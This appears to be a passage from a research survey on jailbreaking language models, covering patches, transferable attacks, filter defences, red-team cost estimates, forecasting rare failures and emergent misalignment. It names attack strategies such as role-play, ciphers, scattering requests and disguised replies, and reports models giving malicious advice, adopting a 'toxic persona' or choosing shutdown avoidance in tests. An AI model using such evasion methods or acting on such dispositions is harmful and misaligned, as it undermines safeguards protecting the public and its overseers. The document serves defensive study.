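Patching a language model against one kind of jailbreak can leave it vulnerable to others. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3, released in 2023, to refuse harmful role-play. The model resisted every role-play attack they tried, including one that worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4. It also refused a harmless question presented in the same way, so the training had probably taught it to refuse the format as well as harmful content. Yet for each of the 32 harmful requests in the test, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded.

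Combining simple attacks was especially effective. The best combination succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-4, although none of the simple attacks in it exceeded 40% alone. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) attributes such results to the narrow reach of safety training, since a model may have learned to resist each attack separately but never have seen them combined.

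### A repair for the opening words

To test their explanation, Qi and colleagues tried to repair Llama-2-7B-Chat by fine-tuning it on 256 examples that paired a harmful request with a refusal. In about half of the training cases, the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, so the model had to learn to stop partway through. They also trained it on its own earlier replies to ordinary requests to keep it useful.

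They then tried three kinds of attack. The first supplied the start of a harmful reply, much as the training examples did. The second added text found by automated search to the request, and the third sampled many replies under varied settings. The training examples did not imitate either of these two attacks. The table gives attack success rates, with two sets of harmful requests for each of the last two attacks.

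| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of the reply supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Searched text, first set | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Searched text, second set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling, first set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling, second set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

One repair reduced all three kinds of attack, which would be surprising if they had separate causes. The reduction was uneven, though. Text found by search still worked about half as often as before on the first set, so that attack probably has other causes too. The search was also designed to make the model begin its reply agreeably, which is the weakness the repair addressed. An attacker who knew about the repair would search for something else, as the new Go attackers did after each of KataGo's patches.

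The repair had little effect on ordinary use, lowering the model's score in a helpfulness comparison from 51.8% to 49.5%. The model remained vulnerable to deliberate retraining on harmful data, although in several cases less than before.

Later work supports extending refusal deeper into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that made models more resistant to attacks that supply the start of a reply. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the method also suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the difference in a model's internal activity between harmful and harmless replies becomes clearer as the reply gets longer, though mainly at the special markers that normally introduce a reply. The model may therefore have the information it needs to stop, even when it has not been trained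 to use it.

### One example of each attack

A company usually has to respond before it understands the cause of a jailbreak. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, measured how much protection it can get from a few examples. They used six published attack strategies:

- having another AI rewrite a request until it works
- hiding the request in a writing or coding task
- persuading the model to relax its rules
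- filling the prompt with examples of harmful answers
- escalating gradually over a conversation
- putting the request into a cipher

Each strategy also had a variant that the defences were not given in advance, such as a different cipher or a different writing task. The harmful requests used for training and testing did not overlap. The targets were GPT-4o and two smaller open models, each behind a filter that read the prompt first.

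All five defences began by using a language model to generate many variants of each observed jailbreak, with 1,000 attempts per strategy. The first defence used these variants to write text patterns that block matching prompts, and the second retrained the filter. The third trained a simple classifier on numerical summaries of prompts. The fourth showed the filter the five known attacks most similar to the new prompt, and the fifth added a reminder of the model's principles to the user's prompt.

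With one example of each strategy, both the text patterns and the retrained filter cut the success rate of the known strategies more than 15-fold. The retrained filter did far better, cutting success rates more than 240-fold on known strategies and more than 15-fold on unseen variants. The known strategies kept about 0.4% of their former success rate and the variants about 6.4%, 16 times as much. The text patterns lost much more of their effect on the variants, as expected of a defence that matches wording.

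The extra examples accounted for much of the benefit. The average success rate of attacks on the retrained filter, across known strategies and variants, fell from 12% without them to about 1.3% with the full set. Using a more capable model to write the examples also helped the retrained filter, but the number of examples mattered more.

All five defences made the system refuse more harmless requests, which Peng and colleagues took from a public collection of real conversations. The retrained filter caused the smallest increase. They had set its threshold so that the refusal rate on the training data stayed the same, and they suspect that it did well partly because it had trained on harmless requests from the same collection. Those requests had also been screened for inappropriate content, so they probably include few legitimate questions about poisons or computer viruses, which a new filter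 is most likely to block by mistake.

### Success within a strategy and weakness between strategies

These results fit several clusters of jailbreaks. A patch should then work well against attacks that use the same strategy and poorly against those that use a different one. If every jailbreak were a separate fault, each example used in the repair would protect only against itself, and the repair could not have stopped so many attacks on new requests. Patching role-play would also have protected Claude v1.3 from encoded requests if all jailbreaks had one cause and the patch removed it.

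*Rapid Response* confirms only the first half of this prediction, because it gave its defences an example of each of the six strategies. A direct test of the second half would train the filter on five strategies and measure its effect on the sixth. The variants were also fairly simple changes chosen in advance, whereas a real attacker can keep adjusting a prompt until it gets past the new filter. And a filter keeps certain prompts from reaching the model without removing the cause of the failures, much as Waymo's interim remedy kept its cars away from floods.

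The same pattern appears between subjects. Timm and colleagues tested xAI's Grok 4.3 and its successor, Grok 4.5, with attacks that experts had assembled. They found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. But Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in chemistry, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives and hacking, so whatever xAI did about biology did not carry over to those subjects.

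Timm and colleagues also compared the experts' attacks with random combinations of the same building blocks. The experts' attacks succeeded far more often, but both kinds tended to work best against the same pairings of model and subject. Across ten pairings, the rank correlation between the two success rates was 0.93, where 1 would mean the same order. A model's weakness on a subject therefore seems to depend more on how well the company has defended that subject than on the details of an attack.

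Some researchers expected companies to have patched the exact prompts used in public jailbreaks, so they looked for the underlying methods instead of copying the prompts word for word. A company's reported success rate for a patch may cover only the exact prompt. After a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 in 2026, Anthropic reinstated the model with a filter that it said blocked the specific exploit more than 99% of the time, according to CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses prompt industry response*. That figure doesn't measure how well the filter blocks held-out variants, which is a better test of a patch.

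### Jailbreaks that transfer between models

A jailbreak that works on one language model often works on another, just as an adversarial image that fools one classifier often fools another. Angell and colleagues tried to predict when this happens. They applied 33 attack strategies to 313 harmful requests and tested them on 20 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) from three families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion weights.

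Two models were compared by giving both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recording their internal activity near the end of each prompt. Within each model, each prompt was paired with the 100 other prompts that produced the most similar activity. The similarity of the two models was the number of pairs found in both, divided by the number found in at least one.

Jailbreaks that were strong on one model were more likely to succeed on another, and strength on the first model predicted success on the second better when the two models were more similar. No pair of highly similar models had weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. The relationship between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion weights.

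Angell and colleagues then deliberately made models more similar through distillation. They trained a student model on a teacher model's replies to 52,000 harmless requests, and mixed in the student's own refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful ones. In the pair that changed most, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked on the student became more likely to work on the teacher, even though the training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests.

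They conclude that jailbreaks exploit something in how models represent text, and that the limited reach of safety training does not fully explain them. Stevinson and colleagues give a similar account of adversarial images, in which attacks transferred between networks that arranged concepts in similar ways. The distillation experiment is good evidence that ordinary behaviour and vulnerability are linked, but it does not show that internal representations are the cause, because a student model also picks up its teacher's style and habits of reply.

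Transfer also makes patching harder. An attacker can train a student model on harmless replies from a company's chatbot, develop jailbreaks on the student in private, and send the company only the finished prompts. Retraining the chatbot to refuse more would not prevent this, so Angell and colleagues recommend separate filters, which the company can update independently of the model.

### Borrowing a defence from a similar model

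If similar models have similar weaknesses, they might also benefit from the same defences. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) studied 82 models from 24 providers. It converted each model's replies into numbers and mapped the models so that those with similar replies were close together.

A model's position helped to predict how vulnerable it was to 2,622 test prompts. Combined with the model's results on just 50 of those prompts, the position identified the most vulnerable quarter of models with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and guessing would score about 0.25. Even replies to harmless prompts helped to predict vulnerability, which fits the link that Angell and colleagues found.

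Their defence was a single example of a refused attack, placed before the user's prompt. For each of 23 models, they chose the best of 220 examples, then tried it on other models. A defence from the nearest model on the map lowered the attack success rate by 32.7 percentage points, compared with 28.6 for a defence from a model by the same provider. Defences developed on three well-chosen models achieved 93% of the reduction available from all 23. These figures come from a judge that looked for refusal phrases. With a language model as judge, the first two reductions were 22.1 and 21.2 points, so choosing the nearest model was barely better than choosing one by the same provider.

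Among the models for which Helm and colleagues had chosen the defences, the share of harmless requests answered fell from 73% to 41%. On attacks not used to choose the defence, harmful answers fell about as much as answers to harmless requests. The example had mostly taught the models to refuse more requests of every kind. This can work very well against new attacks without removing any cause of jailbreaks, so tests of a patch need held-out harmless requests as well as held-out attacks.

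### Better filters

Anthropic's work on filters shows that a company can reduce both jailbreaks and mistaken refusals. Its 2025 system had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two ways around it. Attackers could scatter the parts of a request among harmless material, or get the model to reply in disguised language that looked innocent when read without the prompt.

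They replaced the prompt classifier with one that reads the reply together with the prompt, and dropped the separate reply classifier, which had contributed to the failures because it lacked the context it needed. A later version screened everything with a classifier that needed little compute and passed about a tenth of the traffic to a more accurate one. Red-teamers then tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, a serious hole is an attack that got answers to more than five of them in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

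| System | Red-team queries | Serious holes | Holes per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply read separately | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Prompt and reply read together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The rate halved, but the counts are small. If the first two systems had been equally secure, there would still have been about a 25% chance of finding at least 13 of their 15 holes in the older one, because it received three-quarters of the queries. Counting both newer systems together lowers the chance of such an uneven split to about 8%. The true chance may be higher, since a red-teamer who finds one hole can probably find related ones.

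The time attackers needed supports the same conclusion. Four attacks got the oldest system to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work. Only one attack did so against its replacement, and it took 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme found an attack that got the two-stage version to answer all eight questions about as fully as an unprotected model would. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

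The final version also reads the model's internal activity. Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours of testing, and it had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities of all the systems. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for the 2025 system. It needed about a fortieth of the computing power of the first version to read prompts and replies together. The defence that Helm and colleagues tested improved largely by refusing more, but this system did not.

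Jailbreaks that get past filters may also make a model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 scored 74% on a difficult science test when asked normally, but 32% and 49% under two attacks that scattered the question and disguised the answer. The gap between those two scores suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

### How long a jailbreak takes an expert

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, compares two systems released six months apart. It took an expert 10 minutes to get a universal jailbreak for biological misuse working on the first and more than seven hours on the second, about 40 times as long. The first jailbreak required finding and applying a publicly known weakness, whereas the second required inventing a new attack. Part of the 40-fold difference may therefore come from patching publicly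 known weaknesses.

Progress has been much slower elsewhere. The same model could be far easier to jailbreak on subjects other than biological misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, an undated talk from the institute, the speaker says that jailbreaking new models from different companies could take from about 30 minutes to five hours. The institute found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097), and attributes the differences in resistance mainly to how much effort companies put into defence.

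The institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Attacks on the best-defended subjects had become much harder but were still possible.

Timm and colleagues expressed the cost in dollars. In July 2026 they tried 1,000 random combinations of attack methods and 500 combinations chosen by experts on each of four leading models.

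| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The last two costs come from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and are statistical lower bounds for someone using the same random search. The test also excluded attacks that adapt to a model's responses.

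### When someone is looking for the rare failure

A failure is rare for ordinary users if they seldom type the prompt that triggers it, but an attacker can search for that prompt, as the Go attackers did with loops. The risk from attackers then depends on how long the search takes. At 8.8 serious holes per million red-team queries, an attacker as skilled as the red-teamers would need about 110,000 queries on average to find one. A tenfold improvement would raise that to 1.1 million. But once someone finds a universal jailbreak, they can reuse and share it, and it will work on most requests until the company notices.

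An attacker can also switch methods. Suppose that 28 methods each work on 10% of harmful requests. If their successes are independent, at least one method will work on 1 − 0.9^28, or about 95%, of requests, but if they all work on the same requests, the total stays at 10%. Clustering can therefore help the defender, because a second method adds little when it works on mostly the same requests as the first.

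Patches change which attacks people use. A filter that stops 99% of role-play attacks will lower the success rate in the company's logs at first, but attackers will then move to methods the filter does not recognise. Bishop and Bloomfield's bound does not apply when the mix of inputs changes in this way.

Making a model harder to jailbreak still has value. Someone who must send 100,000 suspicious queries is easier to detect and ban than someone who needs ten, and most people lack the skill or patience to try. This protects the public less if another capable model is easier to break. In July 2026, an attacker who failed against Claude Fable 5 could have tried Grok 4.5, where the estimated cost of an attack was about 240 times lower.

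A quick patch helps more if the company learns of the jailbreak before an attacker has done much harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. Peng and colleagues write that rapid response works best when an attacker needs many answers over a long period, because the company then has time to notice and react. A patch made the next day is too late if a single answer is enough to cause great harm.

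## Estimating language-model failures too rare to appear in tests

If a single answer can do great harm, a company needs to know how likely that answer is before it releases the model. Ordinary safety tests are too small to measure this. They typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while a popular service handles billions a day. If one query in a million gets a dangerous answer, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of including one, but a billion queries will include about a thousand. If a test of 1,000 queries produces no failures, the failure rate is probably below 0.3%, but a rate just under that would still mean nearly three million failures in a billion queries.

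Testers also usually take only one or a few answers to each prompt. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared such tests with repeated sampling on about 90 safety prompts. Models with similar scores on three answers per prompt could have substantially different failure rates when they answered the same prompts many times. Some of the difference may come from the higher temperature used in the repeated tests. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

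### Elicitation probabilities

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this randomness to learn more from each test query. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses 99 times in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1%. A test that records only refusals doesn't distinguish this query from one that elicits the behaviour once in a billion tries, although the first is much more likely to produce a failure.

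Small probabilities add up over many queries, as they do over repeated tries of one jailbreak. A million queries with a one-in-a-million chance each have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure. But a few queries with unusually high elicitation probabilities often account for most of the risk, so Jones and colleagues try to forecast the highest of these probabilities.

They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They then assume that among the riskiest queries

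ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ a·ψ + b

where a is negative. They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The score that one query in n exceeds is then −(ln n + b)/a. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect such a line. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random draws follows one of three distributions, and for one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the line is straight. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel partly by analogy with the scaling laws for training, so the straight line is an assumption that has to be checked against data.

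For example, in a hypothetical test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-riskiest query is at about the one-in-100 level and the riskiest is at about the one-in-1,000 level. The forecast extends the line through the ten riskiest queries to rarer levels.

| Rarity of the query | Elicitation probability | Score ψ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | −2.91 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 | Measured |
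| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | −1.53 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | −0.83 | Forecast |
| 1 in a million | 32% | −0.14 | Forecast |

Each tenfold step in rarity adds 0.69 to the score, which halves the exponent of the probability, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻². If the line continues, the model fails on about six answers per million. A test that took one answer to each of 1,000 queries would have about a 0.6% chance of catching a failure, while a service that answered a billion queries would produce about 6,000 failures.

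Now suppose elicitation probabilities level off at 1 in 10,000, so no query is riskier than the worst one in the test. The service would produce only about 150 failures in a billion queries. The test results would look the same in both cases, because the two models differ only on queries too rare for the test to include.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tried the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, they had a model write 100,000 queries designed to get the answer out of several Claude models. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of these queries and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save compute, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which is lower than the probability of giving any harmful answer at all.

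Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings the share was 72%, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. For the average to be that high, the other 28% of forecasts must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so the method was usually fairly good but sometimes too inaccurate to be useful. Larger tests reduced the average error, from about a factor of 100 with 100 test queries to about 20 with 1,000.

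The straight-line method did better than fitting a bell curve to all the scores. The bell curve's estimates were off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude and were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. A model's behaviour on typical queries is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour on the riskiest ones. A smaller, more realistic experiment sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword that a useful answer would contain. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed on more than half of its tries.

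They also tested behaviour that no attacker was trying to produce. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself, under 100,000 instructions about its job and personality. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 points where no instruction in the test had made the bad choice the more likely one. A model's choices on such questions may not match what it would do in real tasks.

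All these forecasts covered deployments at most about a thousand times larger than the test. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending the line a million times beyond the data. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but they couldn't check because measuring the true values would take too much computation. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real attackers change their queries in response to a model's defences.

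### When the test lacks a whole kind of query

Even if test and deployment queries come from the same source, a small test can miss a rare kind of query. Suppose one query in 10,000 in the example uses an encoding the model was never trained to refuse, and the model always complies with these queries. The failure rate would be about 106 per million instead of six. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no such query, in which case its ten highest scores would produce the same line as before.

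Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out how much this problem contributes to the error. They write the difference between the forecast and the highest score in deployment as, approximately,

forecast − actual = T + C − G

T is noise from which queries happen to be in the test. It usually makes the forecast too high, because the method tends to treat the top test scores as more common than they are. C arises because the true tail may curve away from the line in either direction. G is zero or positive. It appears when the deployment includes a rare, high-risk kind of query that the test lacks, and it always makes the forecast too low.

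On users' real chatbot prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic, the forecast of how often a model would start its reply with an offensive word was too low for all eleven models tested. In one of the worse cases, extrapolating from 250 prompts to only 2,050 gave a forecast that was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude). Jones and colleagues' forecasts had more often been too high. Their queries for each question all came from one model following the same instructions, which probably left less room for an unexpected kind of query.

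Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast more accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries at random into a small "test" and a large "deployment", extrapolate from the first to the second, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. These adjustments could also make failures more predictable by making them more frequent. In one run without safeguards, the forecast error fell by almost 90%, but the highest chance of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore blocks any adjustment that would directly raise a query's risk of failure.

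One experiment used a small language model that had a secret password in its instructions and had to keep users from extracting it. About 0.3% of the prompts were strong attacks that an automated search had found. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords about 60-fold and made the password much harder to extract. Training that only tried to lower the risk reduced the error less than sixfold.

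Some earlier attempts on the toxic prompts ruined the models' replies. A version that changed the model as little as possible reduced the squared error on those prompts 3.2-fold.

In all these experiments, the training data included the rare kind of query, and the new passwords were vulnerable to the same kinds of attack. The training therefore helps a developer who has plenty of examples of a rare kind of query and wants to rely on small tests later, but it gives no protection against kinds the developer has never collected.

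### Estimating the failure rate after fine-tuning

Rare failures also make it hard to measure how well a developer has trained a model out of a known failure. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives the example of a model that sometimes compares secret passwords insecurely. In 2,000 attempts each, both the original model and a version trained to write secure code typically made no mistakes. This shows that mistakes are rare in both, but not whether the training made them rarer. Counting enough mistakes to compare the two took a few hundred thousand attempts.

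Their method makes the failure common, measures it, and works backwards. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Fine-tuning changes these probabilities, and Reichherzer and colleagues reverse the change:

ln p_α = ln p_original + α·(ln p_original − ln p_tuned) + constant

Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and setting it to 0 gives the original. Positive values push the model in the direction opposite to the fine-tuning. At α = 4.5, the model in the example made the mistake in 124 of 1,024 attempts, or 12%.

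They next estimate how steeply the logarithm of the failure rate rises with α. One batch is enough, because the slope equals the average rate at which the log-probability of each failing answer rises with α, which can be computed from the models' token probabilities. For illustration, a slope of 1.7 would mean that lowering α by 5.5, from 4.5 to its value for the fine-tuned model, gives a failure rate of 0.12·exp(−1.7·5.5), or about one in 100,000 attempts. The calculation assumes that the slope is constant over this range. To choose a starting point where this is plausible, they measure how far the model's outputs have shifted at various values of α, which doesn't require labeling any failures.

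Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 estimates with rates found by direct counting, some below one in 10,000, and 37 were within a factor of three. All the tests used short pieces of code and one model with 8 billion weights. The method also requires the token probabilities of both versions, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed model.

Unseen kinds of failure also caused errors here. An alternative to the straight line is to reweight each failure in the batch by how likely the fine-tuned model is to produce it, but this works only if the amplified model fails in the same ways. On one coding task, none of the faulty programs that the fine-tuned model wrote appeared in the amplified batch, and reweighting gave a failure rate about 75 times too low. The straight-line estimate was 31% too high on that task and eight times too low on another.

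With this method, a developer could measure how a patch affects failures too rare to count directly. To find out whether the patch generalised, the developer could repeat the estimate on related failures left out of the fine-tuning. Each failure needs its own automatic check, so this only works for failures someone has already thought of.

### How many modes has nobody seen?

Developers can estimate how often they will meet new failure modes without knowing what they are. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next item is new as the fraction of items so far that have occurred exactly once. If 50 of 1,000 test sessions each showed a failure mode that appeared in no other session, the estimated chance that the next session shows a new mode is about 5%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies this method to facts in training data.

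Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed an upper bound on this chance that stays valid however often a developer checks it, so the developer can stop testing as soon as the bound is low enough. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents. A language model found the failures, and software grouped their descriptions into 538 modes. At first, the chance that a session would reveal a new mode was about 15%, the overall failure rate. After 3,000 sessions it had fallen below 10%, a reduction of well under a factor of ten.

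This slow fall is weaker evidence of a long tail than it seems. A 15% failure rate implies about 740 failed sessions, or 1.4 per mode, so the software classified most failures as unique. Even if every failed session had been its own mode, the chance of drawing a new one would have fallen to about 8% after 3,000 draws, because the experiment drew sessions at random with replacement. The result therefore depends heavily on how finely the software divided the failures.

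### A catalogue that grows with the logarithm of failures

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Architecture of Errors* that the number of failure modes is manageable if a developer considers one narrowly defined deployment at a time, such as the review of one country's contracts with fixed tools, documents and standards for a correct answer. They call such a deployment a "patch". Across all possible uses, they say, new failure modes can appear without end, and no finite list of fixes can cover them all.

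That negative result follows almost directly from its premise that there will always be more failures that need new fixes. It also concerns the worst case. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many uncovered modes could together account for a negligible share of failures.

Within one deployment, they postulate that the number of modes discovered after T observed failures is at most

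A + σ·ln T

until it reaches the deployment's total, where A and σ are constants. If discovery keeps pace with this limit, finding q more modes multiplies the number of failures a developer must observe by exp(q/σ). With their planning value of σ = 1.85, five more modes require about 15 times as many observed failures, and ten require about 220 times as many. This would be good news about the modes that remain, since each would have to be very rare. Böhme and Falk's fuzzers found new bugs at a similar logarithmic pace.

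Arbuzov and colleagues present this as a postulate, not a result. They obtained σ by setting A to zero and dividing the number of categories in a published list of errors by the natural logarithm of the number of failures used to compile it. For ErrorAtlas, they used 17 categories and about 10,000 failures, which gives 17/ln(10,000), or about 1.85. Other lists gave values as low as 0.87, and at that value finding five more modes would require about 300 times as many failures.

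Other curves also fit a single point. The number of different words in a text grows roughly as a power of its length (Heaps' law). If the number of failure modes grew this way and also reached 17 at 10,000 failures, finding five more would take only about 2.3 times as many failures, and the remaining tail would be much heavier. To choose between the curves, researchers would have to count the modes in samples of increasing size from one deployment. Arbuzov and colleagues knew of no such count for any list of language-model errors.

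### What the categories measure

The way researchers built these lists makes a small number of categories likely. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, 2026) built ErrorAtlas from a sample of about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets. The calculation of σ used 10,000 failures, and using 7,000 would raise σ only to 1.92. One language model described the first major error in each wrong answer and then sorted the descriptions into categories. The researchers instructed it to use at most 25 categories and to name general skills instead of particular subjects, so a mistake about anatomy would count as a "factual error".

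ErrorAtlas also leaves out rare categories, where a long tail would show up. Its 17 top-level categories have subcategories. When Ashury-Tahan and colleagues applied the method to one dataset of exam questions, they got five categories. They found that these did not overlap despite the limited sample, and suggested that the method is not sensitive to sample size. But a method that allows at most 25 categories and favors broad names would tend to produce a similar number however many failures it examined.

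The evidence from code has a similar weakness. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a study in which two types of error accounted for 86% of failures on a set of programming problems. The more common type, at 64%, was AssertionError, which Python reports when a check in the program fails. On these problems, it usually means only that the program ran and gave a wrong answer. Two programs can produce the same error for unrelated reasons, so fixing one may not help fix the other.

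With σ = 1.85, the postulate would allow about 12 modes for the roughly 740 failures in the coding-agent sessions, but Li, Hays and colleagues counted 538. This difference shows how much the number of modes can depend on the labels. It does not refute a claim about a single deployment, because the sessions came from many different projects.

Li, Hays and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new only if the fixes for earlier failures would not have prevented it. This definition would be more useful for patching, though they did not use it in their main experiment. By that standard, some of ErrorAtlas's categories probably belong together. Arbuzov and colleagues point out that letting a model run Python can prevent calculation mistakes in arithmetic, unit conversion and counting, which ErrorAtlas lists separately. In one study they cite, this raised a model's score on a set of hard arithmetic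 problems from 20.1% to 61.5%, and the remaining errors came from misunderstanding the problem. Other categories probably need splitting, because in another study they cite, seeing the result of running its code helped a model fix syntax errors and undefined names but not errors of logic.

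## Training a language model out of one kind of misbehaviour

A lie gives developers more reason than a calculation mistake does to suspect a deeper cause. A language model that deceives its users might also sabotage its own tests or help a criminal, and all three might come from one disposition it picked up in training. If so, repairing that disposition would reduce all these kinds of misbehaviour at once, and careless training that strengthened it would make them all worse. Researchers call such misbehaviour misalignment because it goes against what the model's developers intended.

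### Insecure code and bad advice about cars

In 2025 Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The insecure code alone did not cause this, because the misbehaviour did not spread when users in the training examples asked for such code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class.

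Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions and gave each one a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer and tested them on 44 unrelated prompts. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical.

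Training the model on wrong answers in any of the subjects made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers in the same subjects did not. One copy trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for ten quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonish ones, but the grader excluded absurd replies as incoherent, and the cartoonish data produced more of those.

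A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned after the new training as the ordinary version did, so the loss of safety training does not seem to explain the effect. The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. A score contains far less information than a written example, so they suspect that the training drew on something the model had already learned.

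Turner and others, whose work Wang and colleagues summarise, got misaligned answers 40% of the time from a model with 14 billion weights, while 99% of its answers stayed coherent. They also tried changing as little of the network as possible, down to a rank-one change in a single weight matrix. Such a change replaces the matrix W with W + b·aᵀ, where a and b are vectors, so it responds to only one pattern in the input and pushes the output in only one direction. It would be hard to explain misbehaviour with such a simple cause as dozens of separate faults.

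Most of this evidence comes from deliberately incorrect data written by a language model. When Wang and colleagues used text written by people, they saw broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment also varied from question to question, and that a model's internal activity on a question before the harmful training helped to predict how badly it would answer afterwards.

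### Turning the misbehaviour up and down

To find out what the different datasets had changed in common, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, each with its own direction. Out of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the harmful training. They then tested each by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the network's activity as it writes:

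h′ = h + s·v

Here h is the activity in the network's middle layer, v is the direction of the feature and s is the strength of the push. A negative s weakens the feature. They kept s small enough that at most 10% of the answers became incoherent, and identified the ten features that controlled the misbehaviour most strongly.

The strongest feature responds to speech by morally dubious characters and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. The researchers called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in models trained on bad advice or insecure code. The change in this feature alone was enough to distinguish every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one.

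Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, some of them villains. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad advice about brakes. Making the model imitate a villain more strongly therefore reduces its error on the harmful examples, but also makes it show the villain's other habits.

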